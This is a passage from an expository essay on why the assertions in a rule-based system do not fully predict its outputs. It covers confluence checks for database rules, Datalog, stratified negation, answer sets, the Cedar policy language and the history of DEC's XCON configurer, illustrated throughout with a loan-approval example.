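This works only if no approval can cause a flag. If another rule flags any applicant who has just had a second loan approved, the flag depends on an approval and the approval depends on the absence of a flag, so neither can be worked out before the other.

Sometimes the rules' conditions need fixing rather than their order. Grew's *Lesson 5 • Confluence*, part of a tutorial for a tool that rewrites grammatical annotations, has two rules for words tagged V. One changes the tag to AUX, for auxiliary verbs, and the other changes it to VERB. Both rules match every V, and once either has been applied to a word, neither matches it again. Always applying one rule first would make the output predictable but give every V the same tag. The rules need a condition that distinguishes auxiliaries from other verbs.

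### Testing database rules before anyone installs them

The most thorough early work on checking rules for confluence came from databases. Many database systems can run rules automatically when data change. Hanson and Widom (1993), in *An overview of production rules in database systems*, list uses such as enforcing constraints and keeping derived data up to date. One rule can trigger another without anyone watching. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes Aiken and colleagues, who wrote in 1995 that rule processing "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer".

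*Behavior of Database Production Rules* (Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein, 1992) gives methods for analysing a rule set before it runs to check for termination, confluence and a property called observable determinism.

To check for termination, the analyst draws a graph with a node for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another if the first might activate the second. If the graph has no cycle, the rules cannot keep activating one another, so every run ends.

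To test for confluence, the analyst checks whether each pair of rules commutes, meaning that firing them in either order leads to the same state with the same rules active. Two rules are certain to commute if neither rule's action can affect whether the other's condition holds or what the other's action does. If every pair commutes, the rule set is confluent. The loan rules fail this check because the flag that rule 2 adds makes rule 1's condition false. The programmer can then rewrite one of the rules or set a priority between them.

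Observable determinism concerns what a user sees, such as messages on a screen. Two rules that each print a message and change nothing in the database are confluent, but the messages can appear in either order. Rules that show the user nothing are observably deterministic, even if the final data depends on the order in which they run.

The analysis is conservative. A rule set that passes is safe, but a rule set that fails may be safe too. The 1992 method compares rules only superficially, by looking at which data one rule changes and the other reads. Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (1994), improved on it by examining the content of the conditions. Their examples are rules for a bank:

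- *Bad-account* sets the interest rate to 0% on any account with a balance below 500.
- *SF-bonus* adds one percentage point to the rate of San Francisco customers with balances above 5,000 and rates below 3%, once the bank has more than 1,000 customers there.
- *Raise-rate* raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%.

*Bad-account* and *SF-bonus* both read and change interest rates, so the 1992 method cannot show that they commute. But one rule applies only to balances below 500 and the other only to balances above 5,000, so they never apply to the same account. The newer method works out how one rule's action could affect the other's condition, discards contradictory cases such as a balance in both ranges, and so shows that the rules commute.

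A commutativity test would reject *bad-account* and *raise-rate*, even though the pair is harmless. Consider an account with a balance of 300 and a rate of 1.5%. If *raise-rate* fires first, the rate goes to 2% and then to 0%. If *bad-account* fires first, the rate goes to 0%, and *raise-rate* no longer applies. Both orders end at 0%, but the rules do not commute because *bad-account* can prevent *raise-rate* from firing. Local confluence allows this because one branch can take more steps than the other to reach the same result. Commutativity is stricter, but a program can test it by examining only the two rules, without following every possible later chain of firings.

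No refinement can remove the problem completely, because Baralis and Widom's method must determine whether any database could satisfy a given combination of conditions, and no procedure can settle that in every case. When the method finds no contradiction, it treats the rules as potentially interfering and lists the ones responsible so that a programmer can examine them.

Constraint Handling Rules is a language mostly used for writing constraint solvers. Its theoretical definition leaves the choice of rule so open that a program's behaviour is meaningful only if the program is confluent. Garcia de la Banda (2003) describes a more exact definition, which matches the implementations, and a checker that can establish confluence for some programs. Even this definition leaves some choices open from the programmer's point of view.

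### Datalog and the least fixpoint

Another approach is to restrict the language so that order cannot affect the results. Datalog is a database language that looks like Prolog, but its basic form has no cut, no "not" and no terms that build new objects out of old ones. The engine usually works forward, applying every rule to the known facts and adding the results, then repeating until a round adds nothing new. The outcome is the least fixpoint, the smallest set that contains the original facts and everything the rules derive from facts in the set.

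For the ancestor program and its family of five, the first round gives the four parent-child pairs, the second adds the three grandparent-grandchild pairs, the third adds two more pairs, and the fourth adds one. The fifth adds nothing, so the engine stops with ten ancestor pairs. All four versions of the program give the same ten, including the version that never answers in Prolog. If a clerk mistakenly enters Rose as Martha's parent, the engine derives all 25 possible pairs and stops. It can then answer "no" when asked whether Martha is an ancestor of Peter.

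It follows from Newman's lemma that a Datalog program reaches the same result in whatever order its rules fire. Firing a rule only adds a fact, and an added fact never makes another rule's conditions false. If two rules can fire, either can therefore still fire after the other, and both orders lead to the same facts. The rules can mention only names already in the program and the data, so the number of possible facts is finite and the process ends.

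This freedom also lets several processors apply different rules without coordinating the order. In *The Declarative Imperative*, Hellerstein says interest in data-centric languages is growing partly because they "parallelize naturally".

In exchange, Datalog cannot define the numerals by a successor rule, as Prolog can, because the rule would create new objects without end. Plain forward evaluation also derives every ancestor pair even if the user asked about only one, although many systems first rewrite the rules to avoid this. A Datalog rule cannot delete a fact either, so it cannot replace someone's old age with the new one on their birthday. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* presents Statelog, an extension that adds states to Datalog so that its rules can capture much of what database rules do.

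### Stratified negation

Adding "not" to rule conditions brings the loan problem back, because a new fact can now make a true condition false. Stratified negation solves this by sorting conclusions into layers. If a rule's condition negates a conclusion, that conclusion must be in a lower layer than the one the rule draws. The engine finishes each layer before starting the next, so when it checks that a conclusion is absent, no later rule can add it.

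This works like the loan repair, except that the engine derives the stages from the rules, so nobody has to set a priority. It also handles the variant in which rule 2 flags any application with no identity check on file, where postponing the "not" conditions was not enough. Identity checks form the bottom layer, flags the middle one and approvals the top one. A rule set's conclusions can sometimes be sorted into layers in more than one way, but the result is always the same.

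Some rule sets have no such layers. If a second approval causes a flag, flags and approvals would each have to come before the other, so the engine rejects the program. Like the database analysis, this check rejects some sensible rules. In a two-player game, a position is won if some move leads to a position that is not won for the opponent. If positions never repeat, working backward from the end of the game settles every position. But "won" depends on "not won", so the rule is not stratified.

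### Tabling in Prolog

Tabling keeps Prolog's backward search but removes many of its endless loops. The engine records in a table each goal it tries to prove, along with the answers found so far. If it meets the same goal again while still working on it, it suspends that line of reasoning instead of starting over, tries the other clauses, and resumes whenever a new answer for the goal appears in the table.

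In the version of the ancestor program that never answers, the search for Rose's ancestors immediately leads the engine back to the same goal. With tabling, the engine suspends that line of search and uses the short clause to find Rose's parent, Laura. It adds Laura to the table, resumes the suspended search and finds Laura's parent, Caroline, then Charlotte and Martha in the same way. When it finds no more answers, it marks the goal as complete. It can then also answer "no" to questions such as whether Rose is an ancestor of Martha.

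The tables use memory, and they do not help when a goal has infinitely many answers, so a request to list all the numerals still never finishes. Tabling also works poorly with the cut, which can abandon a goal before its table is complete. Clauses that print or store something are a problem too, because the engine may not run them as often as the programmer expects.

### Answer sets

Sometimes rules conflict and nothing in them decides which should win. In answer set programming, the engine can return each consistent outcome instead of choosing one. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz supplied its definition of an outcome, the stable model or answer set, in 1988. To test whether a set of conclusions is an answer set:

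1. Assume that exactly these conclusions hold.
2. Delete every rule with a "not" condition that the assumption makes false, and drop the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Compute the least fixpoint of what is left, as in Datalog.
4. If the result is the assumed set, it is an answer set.

We can apply this to the lender's rules A and B, leaving out their task conditions. Rule A recommends refusal if the passport has expired and there is no approval. Rule B recommends approval if the income is sufficient and there is no refusal. The applicant has an expired passport and a sufficient income.

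| Assumed conclusions | Rules left after step 2 | What they derive | Answer set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | A and B | refusal and approval | no |
| refusal | A | refusal | yes |
| approval | B | approval | yes |
| refusal and approval | none | nothing | no |

OPS5 would have used a time tag to pick one of the two recommendations. With answer sets, the lender learns that the rules allow both and can add a rule that decides between them. Rules 1 and 2 of the loan example have only one answer set, in which the application has a flag and no approval. If the only rules are that an unflagged application is approved and that an approved application is flagged, there is no answer set, so the programmer can tell that the rules contain a contradiction.

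Deciding whether a program has an answer set is NP-complete, even when its rules contain no variables, so no known method is fast in every case. The number of answer sets can also grow exponentially. Twenty applicants who each have the conflict above give 2 to the power of 20 combinations, or more than a million. A user then has to ask a narrower question, such as which conclusions hold in every answer set. Clingo, a widely used solver, stops at the first answer set by default, so a user who reads only that one may draw conclusions that depend on which answer set the solver found first.

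### A firewall list and Cedar

The lender could also build the priority into the rule language, so that a refusal always beats an approval. A simple comparison is between a firewall and Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar and released it as open source in 2023.

Many firewalls go through a list of rules from the top and apply the first one that matches. Suppose one rule allows traffic from the office network and another blocks machine 7, which is on that network.

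| Order of the rules | Firewall | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| allow the office, block machine 7 | machine 7 allowed | machine 7 denied |
| block machine 7, allow the office | machine 7 denied | machine 7 denied |

In the first row, the firewall never uses the rule about machine 7. Someone who reads that rule by itself would expect the firewall to block the machine.

Every policy in Cedar (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) either permits or forbids something. The engine allows a request only if the request satisfies at least one policy that permits it and none that forbids it. In the paper's example, a to-do list application, one policy lets any user create a list and another forbids interns from doing so. An intern's request to create a list satisfies both policies, so the engine denies it.

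To approve loans with Cedar, the lender would permit approval of complete applications and forbid it for unlisted countries. Neither policy tests for the absence of a flag, and the lender can add a reason for refusal by writing a new "forbid" without changing the existing policies. Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the engine denies any request that satisfies a "forbid" or that no policy permits. Their proofs and random tests also found errors, including nearly two dozen while testing the program against its mathematical model.

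Order can still matter inside one policy. Cedar evaluates conditions from left to right, and a condition that reads a missing item of data causes an error. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores a policy that causes an error, and this applies to a "forbid" as well. Consider this version of the lender's policy:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
unless { resource has country &&
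         ["UK", "France"].contains(resource.country) };
```

If an application gives no country, the first test fails, the engine stops there, and the "forbid" applies. If the programmer swaps the two tests, the engine tries to read the missing country, which causes an error, and the "forbid" no longer applies. An applicant who leaves the field blank then gets the loan. This is another example of the fourth effect, because "gives a country and it is listed" and "its country is listed and it gives one" mean the same in English. Cedar has an optional validator that detects the mistake if the programmer has declared the country to be optional data.

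### What Cedar gives up

A firewall list can hold exceptions to exceptions at any depth, such as a rule allowing the administrator's machine to connect that comes before a rule blocking all others. In Cedar no "permit" can override a "forbid", so the programmer has to write each exception into the "forbid". A firewall can stop at its first match, whereas Cedar has to consider every relevant policy. To save time, Cedar's engine first selects the policies that could apply to the user and the object, and Cutler and colleagues proved that this selection never omits one that matters.

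Cedar also lacks general loops, and its policies can search only for membership in a set or group. Rego, a popular policy language based on Datalog, supports broader searches and lets programmers define how to weigh one rule against another. Cutler and colleagues think this makes Rego policies harder to understand, since each author can settle conflicts differently. In their speed tests on three sample applications, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. They built Cedar, so the comparison is not independent, and they acknowledge that Rego would do much better if the application worked out group memberships in advance.

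Cedar's restrictions let its tools compare two sets of policies over every possible request, whereas no procedure can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues replaced the two policies about creating lists with a single one that permits everyone except interns. The tool found a request on which the versions differ. Under the new version, Aaron could no longer see the lists he already owned, because the original "permit" had covered that too. On the sample applications, such a check took 75 milliseconds on average.

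Cedar only decides whether an action may go ahead. Another program carries it out, and the order of those actions can still affect later decisions. If a policy forbids approving a second loan to the same person, and that person submits two applications, only the first to arrive can be approved.

Recent uses of such rules also separate decision from action. In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that checks what AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) try to do against a company's rules, such as a ban on refunds above $1,000. The checks run outside the agent's own code. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes AWS Greenlight, which also denies access by default. A language model drafts the rules, and automated reasoning identifies conflicts among them before a team approves them. One early customer, LoanLogics,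 wants to use it to check agents that work with mortgages.

Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), an open-source AWS tool that runs scripts, including ones that AI agents write, uses Cedar as its rule language. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes how Rex checks each operation, such as opening a file, against the policy before the operating system performs it. Because a file name could come to point to a different file between the check and the operation, Rex refers to the open file rather than its name where it can.

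## What a review of the assertions can and cannot predict

Most rule bases lack the safeguards of Datalog or Cedar. The person who has to approve one, such as a physician or a lender's credit officer, may get little more than the assertions in English. If this reviewer reads every assertion and finds them all correct, how much can the reviewer predict about what the system will output for a particular patient or applicant?

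The argument that the assertions alone are not enough has three premises:

1. Reading the assertions can establish at most what follows from them.
2. A system's output also depends on control, on the order in which its input arrives, and on its limits of time and memory.
3. Systems with the same assertions have given different outputs for the same case.

Premise 3 alone would refute the idea that the assertions and the case determine the output. If they did, two systems given the same assertions and the same case would always produce the same output, so a single pair that differs is a counterexample. Premise 2 explains where the difference comes from.

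The evidence for premise 3 on conflicting answers comes from working through exactly defined procedures by hand. OPS5 recommends approval under LEX and refusal under MEA, and anyone with Forgy's manual can check both results. The evidence on missing answers comes from a working system, Cyc, which answered about 1,690 of 3,748 test queries with one set of search weights and about 3,540 with another. The hand-worked cases show that reversals can happen, but not how often. Finding that out would require running one large rule base under two engines on the same cases and comparing the conclusions.

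Premise 1 overstates what the reviewer can work out, since the reviewer also has limited time and will not derive everything that follows from a few thousand rules. In a language as expressive as Prolog, no procedure can determine in every case whether a statement follows. A reviewer could therefore fail to predict the conclusions of even an engine that never missed one that followed from its rules.

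The word "alone" matters in the conclusion because an engine's output is normally fixed once the assertions, the control settings and the sequence of inputs are all fixed. A time limit in seconds is an exception, because a slower computer gets less done. Davis contrasts AI languages with ordinary programming languages, in which only one procedure is a candidate at any moment, so the program text determines what runs next. In a rule-based system several rules can be candidates at once, and a reviewer who reads only the assertions can see which rules are candidates but not which will run next.

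### When control changes only speed

If Kowalski was right that control affects only efficiency, premise 2 is harmless. His claim holds for a rule-based system that meets four conditions:

- The engine derives only what follows from the assertions as the reviewer understands them.
- No later step can cancel or block a conclusion. Plain rules and rules with stratified negation both meet this condition.
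- The engine runs until nothing new follows, and no limit stops it earlier.
- The user gets all the answers, and nothing depends on which one came first.

A Datalog engine that runs to the end satisfies the first three conditions, but the fourth depends on the software around it. Suppose a Datalog program lists the three employees who may handle an insurance claim, and another program assigns the claim to the first one. The list always contains the same three names, but their order determines who gets the claim.

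A reviewer can find "not" conditions and deletions by reading the rules. Some rule sets that contain them are still confluent, so somebody has to check whether order matters. Time limits and the way another program uses the answers don't appear in the rules.

The best evidence that control can be unimportant in practice comes from XCON, which began at Carnegie Mellon under the name R1. The program took a customer's order for a VAX computer, added missing parts, and worked out how some 90 components should fit together. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott writes that it often made no difference which of the satisfied rules R1's interpreter applied. He attributes this to the task, which splits into loosely connected subtasks with a natural order, and to the rules, which contain enough knowledge at each step to place a component correctly, so R1 never has to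 undo earlier work.

Configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. If the choices were independent, that would allow about 10 to the power of 477 different runs. That is too many to compare, but there is no need to compare them if nearly all end in an equally good configuration.

McDermott wrote "often", though, and he added that R1 relied heavily on one part of conflict resolution, the preference for special cases over general rules. In the first version of R1, each subtask had a rule to test whether the subtask was finished. This rule was a general case of all the other rules for the subtask, so it fired only when no other rule could. Read as a claim, it is something like "if the task is to mount the boards, then the boards are mounted", which is false most of the time. An engine without the preference for special cases could have fired it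 before all the boards were mounted.

McDermott also notes that a general rule may never fire in a situation it fits, because a more specific rule fires first and changes the situation. A reviewer who read only the general rule would expect it to apply there. But the reviewer could correct both mistakes after reading one sentence about how the interpreter works. For the small R1 of 1979, a reviewer could probably have predicted much of the system's behavior from the assertions and a little knowledge of control.

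### What soundness guarantees

If the engine is sound and the reviewer has established that all the assertions are true, every conclusion the system reaches is also true, whatever its control strategy. Without knowing the rule order or time limits, the reviewer can therefore predict with certainty that the system will not reach any conclusion known to be false. Safety often depends on this kind of prediction.

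A review of the assertions does not cover what users infer when the system outputs nothing. Suppose a pharmacy's program displays a warning whenever it derives that two drugs interact. Its assertions include that drug A blocks a certain enzyme, that the body needs this enzyme to break down drug B, and that a drug builds up in the body if something blocks the enzyme that breaks it down. A warning about A and B follows from these assertions, but the engine reaches its time limit before deriving it and displays nothing. The program has output nothing false, but the pharmacist sees the same empty screen as for two drugs that do not interact, and hands over both.

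A program can reduce this danger by reporting that it did not finish. Similarly, according to Buchanan, MYCIN told the physician when it had too few facts about a case to reach a reliable conclusion. Buchanan lists six things a program can do when information is missing: stop, ask the user, infer the fact from others, use a default, guess, or skip the item and use what is available.

How a program handles a missing fact can decide whether a loan is approved. Suppose four programs contain the same rule, "if the income is sufficient and the applicant has lived at the same address for a year, approve", and an applicant with sufficient income has no moving-in date on record. The first program asks the clerk for the date. The second finds a two-year-old electricity bill and infers that the condition holds. The third assumes a year by default and approves the loan. The fourth skips the rule, and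 a later rule refuses the application because it has no approval.

Soundness does not apply to actions such as payments, because an action is neither true nor false and so cannot follow from the assertions. The claim that a payment is permitted can follow from them, so Cedar, which only decides on permission, can be proved correct. Soundness does not guarantee conclusions that rest on defaults either, as in Cyc, because a longer search can overturn them.

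The guarantee of soundness is also useless if the assertions contradict one another. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an engine could draw any conclusion at all and still be sound. Large rule bases are at risk of containing contradictions. Buchanan wrote in 1981 that when several experts contribute, programs and knowledge engineers (the people who turn what experts know into rules) can catch only the blatant ones. He recommended that a single expert coordinate all the contributions. Rule-based engines do not derive everything from a contradiction. They draw whichever conclusions their control leads them to first, so a reviewer most needs to know about control when the rules contradict one another.

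### A trace explains one run

Perhaps a reviewer does not need to predict a system's decisions if someone can check each one before it takes effect, as a credit officer can before a loan is paid out. Douglas Lenat, Cyc's founder, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue for this kind of checking in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They list sixteen things that a trustworthy AI system should be able to do, including explaining its answers. They say that language models produce plausible output that may be wrong, and they recommend explicit, curated knowledge with an inference engine that works out its consequences. They argue that people could trust even a long argument from such a system, because every step remains available and an auditor can look up where each piece of knowledge came from.

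When a sound engine gives a positive answer, a reviewer can check the trace of its proof, which is usually much easier than finding the proof. If each step in the trace is valid and each assertion in it is true, the conclusion is true, regardless of how the engine came to try those steps or how many others it abandoned.

The reply fails for the lender's applicant with an expired passport and a good payslip. These are the two traces:

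| | Under LEX | Under MEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts used | the task is to check income; the payslip shows sufficient income | the task is to check identity; the passport has expired |
| Absence tested | no recommendation yet | no recommendation yet |
| Result | recommend approval | recommend refusal |

Every step in both columns is correct. An auditor who receives the first trace will find a true payslip, a rule that the lender approved, and a result that the rule supports. The expired passport is not in the trace because the rule that uses it never fired. Only someone who saw both columns would notice that the decision depended on a setting, and each run produces only one column.

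When a conclusion depends on the absence of something, a short trace cannot fully justify it. An auditor can easily verify "no recommendation yet" by looking at working memory. Verifying "no argument against this default" is much harder, because the auditor has to repeat the search for such an argument or trust that the engine searched far enough. When a system gives no answer, there may be no trace to audit.

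Research on explanation distinguishes accounts of which rules a program used from accounts of its strategy, and MYCIN's WHY command gave only the first. A system could also record its strategy by listing, at every step, the rules that could have fired and what decided between them. For one R1 order, that record would have about 3,000 entries. A determined auditor could read them, but they would describe only that order.

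Predicting a program's behaviour from traces requires collecting many runs and generalising from them, which is testing. DEC used testing to decide whether to trust R1. In October and November 1979 it gave R1 the company's 50 most recent orders, and six experts examined the results. According to McDermott, they spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. R1 made 12 mistakes, and all but two concerned details finer than those that human configurers worked out. The developers fixed the mistakes from each ten orders before running the next ten.

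Because the program changed during the test, 12 in 50 is not an error rate for any one version. Even if a single, unchanged version had configured all 50 orders correctly, its true error rate could still have been as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that estimate would apply only to orders like those 50.

The experts in this test reviewed configurations, not rules. McDermott had used the same method while building the program. When an expert found a fault in one of R1's configurations, discussing it would reveal several related problems, and each problem led to new rules. In five months R1 grew from about 250 rules to about 750, although McDermott had guessed in the spring that it already had half the knowledge it needed. Evidently he could not tell how much was missing by reading the first 250 rules.

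### Reading the control as well

If the assertions are not enough, the reviewer could also read the control strategy. This works well for a small program. The definitions of LEX and MEA take up only a few pages of Forgy's manual, and anyone can work out what the lender's system recommends from two rules, five working-memory elements and the definition of the strategy in use.

A system's conclusions get harder to predict from a review of its assertions as the system grows. LEX ranks matches by their time tags, which depend on every firing so far. Even a reader who knows LEX perfectly cannot rank two matches at step 600 without working through the first 599 steps, which amounts to running the program by hand.

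The table shows what this would involve for XCON. McDermott gives the number of rules for 1979. The numbers up to 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history that draws on the developers' own 1984 retrospective and is the weakest source here. The next number is from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), and the last is from *Configuring the Computer System*, a University of Auckland course text. The right-hand column, calculated from the rule counts, gives the number of pairs that someone would have to compare to rule out every conflict between two rules, as in the confluence tests for database rules.

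| Date | Rules | Pairs of rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | about 250 | 31,000 |
| September 1979 | about 750 | 281,000 |
| end of 1980 | about 850 | 361,000 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | 2 million |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | 5.4 million |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19 million |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | 51 million |

The jump between the last two rows may partly reflect different ways of counting, since Wright (1993), a paper on a later configuration program, still cites estimates of up to 6,000. A computer could make all these comparisons, but people would have to judge the pairs it could not rule out.

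Reviewers would also have to keep rereading XCON's rules. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the rules changed every year, or some 3,100 rules, about 12 every working day. Wright cites DEC's own estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and calls maintaining the rules the most serious drawback of the whole approach.

It helped DEC that McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, so that most pairs could never compete. But he writes that the grouping also allowed each rule to have fewer conditions, because certain things about the state of the configuration could be taken for granted. This makes the rules harder to review, because the reader has to know what earlier subtasks will have left in place. MYCIN's designers, by contrast, had wanted each rule to include all the necessary context in its own conditions.

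### Control inside the rules

Reading the whole interpreter would show only part of how XCON was controlled, because much of the control was in the rules. One rule that McDermott prints, PUT-UB-MODULE-6, has eight conditions. The first is that the most current active context is putting a certain kind of module into a box, and the rest concern a terminal interface that has no panel space yet. The rule's only action is to enter another context, in which the program checks panel space. Although it has the same if-then form as any other rule, its first condition and its action both concern which subtask the program should be working on.

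The Auckland text prints a longer rule from XCON in English, with a comment on the purpose of each condition. The rule puts a disk drive into a cabinet. It has 14 conditions, and six of them are about the order or progress of the work:

| Condition (shortened) | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| The current step is to mount options in containers | selects the group of rules that can fire |
| No disk on the IDC bus is still waiting | holds the rule back until those disks are in place |
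| No waiting disk of this type has a controller nearer the processor | puts disks with nearer controllers first |
| The disk has no connection yet | confirms that the rule still has work to do |
| The controller has no connection to a disk yet | the same |
| No Unibus cabinet has an unused disk space | fills those cabinets first |

(The IDC bus and the Unibus are two of the channels that connected disks to the processor.) Most of the other eight identify the computer, the disk, the controller, the cable and the cabinet.

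According to the comment, the condition about the IDC bus only makes the rule wait, though an engineer could read it as a fact about hardware, perhaps that disks on that bus cannot share a cabinet with this type. The condition about nearer controllers also sets a sequence, but this one can affect the result, because the disks placed first get the space when there is not enough room for all of them. Without this condition, OPS5 would choose between two waiting disks by time tag and could leave the wrong one out of the customer's order.

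Five of the six conditions test for the absence of something, so whether they hold depends on what other rules have done. Suppose DEC introduces a new Unibus cabinet and adds its description to the database, but nobody updates the rule that fills such cabinets. The new cabinet's disk space then stays unused, the last condition in the table stays false, and the disk rule never fires for any order with the new cabinet. Unless another rule places the disk, it is left without a place. A review of the disk rule would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the rule that fills the cabinets.

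A review of the assertions can still predict much of what some systems do. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe a large middle class of systems, between quick direct programming and reasoning from first principles, in which explicit knowledge from experts governs most of the interesting behaviour. XCON fits this description. The conditions in the table are explicit and readable, and the comments show that a person can explain them. Anyone who reads the knowledge base as a program, including its conditions about order, will therefore learn a lot about how XCON behaves. Problems arise when people read it as a list of facts about computers, which is the reading that makes rule-based systems attractive to people who don't program.

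### RIME, the redesign of XCON

Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 XCON's performance was satisfactory, but the system was becoming more and more difficult to change. Developers can keep a system working well for years by testing it and correcting what goes wrong, even if nobody can predict its behaviour from its rules. The difficulty comes when someone has to change a rule and cannot tell what else will change. XCON's size and the constant flow of new products must also have made maintenance hard, so hidden control alone does not explain the difficulty.

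DEC responded by creating a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), and writing a successor to XCON in it. Each RIME rule has a declared role in a problem-solving method. Some rules propose a next step, others reject proposed steps, and others carry out the remaining step. In the lender's case, one rule would propose checking identity, another would propose checking income, and a third would reject the income check until the identity check was done. The order would then no longer depend on when the payslip arrived, and a credit officer who wanted to know why identity comes first could look up the rule.

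Soloway and colleagues evaluated how much easier the new version could be to maintain than the old one. DEC was still writing the new version, so they could assess its potential but had no years of actual maintenance to study. One of them, Judith Bachant, worked in the DEC group responsible for such systems, so this was not an outside evaluation. The rule in the Auckland text is written in a language developed from OPS5. If that language is RIME, the redesign left a good deal of ordering inside individual rules.

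Others had arrived at the same remedy. Davis had proposed meta-rules, and Clancey had rebuilt MYCIN with its strategy written out. *Representation in Knowledge Based Systems* (1985) lists explicit representation of control among its design principles, including the strategy, the current state of the problem and the history of the work. It also recommends minimising assumptions about the context in which knowledge will be used, and XCON's grouped rules did not do this. They agreed on the principle but still lacked a good notation. Davis thought rules suited small pieces of knowledge better than large plans, so he did not advocate meta-rules as the preferred language for strategies, and he considered the design of such a language an open problem.

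Explicit control makes the reviewer's second reading possible, but that reading may still be long. In KnowledgeWorks, according to LispWorks, each context (a group of rules for one stage of the work) has its own conflict resolution strategy, which the programmer sets when defining the context. To review a program with ten contexts, a reviewer might need to know up to ten strategies, as well as which context is active when a given rule matches.

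### Newell's knowledge level

The assertions do support some predictions, and Allen Newell, who helped design the first OPS language, described what kind. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982) he proposed that an observer can describe a system by its goals, available actions and knowledge, while ignoring its data structures and procedures. Under his principle of rationality, a system that knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals selects that action. The symbol level, beneath this description, contains the expressions and the processes that work on them. Conflict resolution, clause order and time limits all belong to the symbol level.

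People often predict one another from what they want and know. If a colleague wants to catch the 9:15 train and knows that it leaves from platform 4, we can expect them to go to platform 4 without knowing how their memory works. Similarly, someone who knows that a lender's system is meant to enforce the lending policy, and that the policy excludes people with expired passports, will expect it to refuse them. This prediction comes from what the assertions mean, so it would be the same for a system written in Prolog or OPS5.

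Newell noted that if several actions would serve the goal, the principle selects all of them and gives no reason to expect one over another. For example, the lender's rules A and B, as written, support both a refusal and an approval, so a reader can predict that the system will recommend one of the two but not which one. Newell also held that the description is radically incomplete, because real systems can fail to use everything they know. A prediction at the knowledge level assumes that every consequence of the assertions is available immediately and without computation, which is not true of any engine with a time limit.

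The assertions predict what a system would conclude if conflict resolution, rule order and meta-rules blocked nothing, and a reviewer can compare the actual output with that prediction. The assertions in the Prolog program for eligible applicants imply that Ann is eligible, yet the program returns nobody. Since the reviewer has already checked the assertions, the mismatch suggests that the order of the conditions is the cause. To a reviewer who had not read the assertions, the empty list would have looked like an ordinary result.

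The assertions also help to show which of these predictions are safer. Buchanan observed that if many lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion, an error in one of them should do little damage. The same ought to apply to a line of reasoning that the engine never tries. If a search misses each of three lines of reasoning one time in ten, and the misses are independent, it misses all three only one time in a thousand. In practice the misses are rarely independent, because a time limit that cuts off one long chain of rules will probably cut off others of the same length. A reviewer can therefore be more confident that the pharmacy's program will print its warning if one short chain leads to it than if three long ones do.
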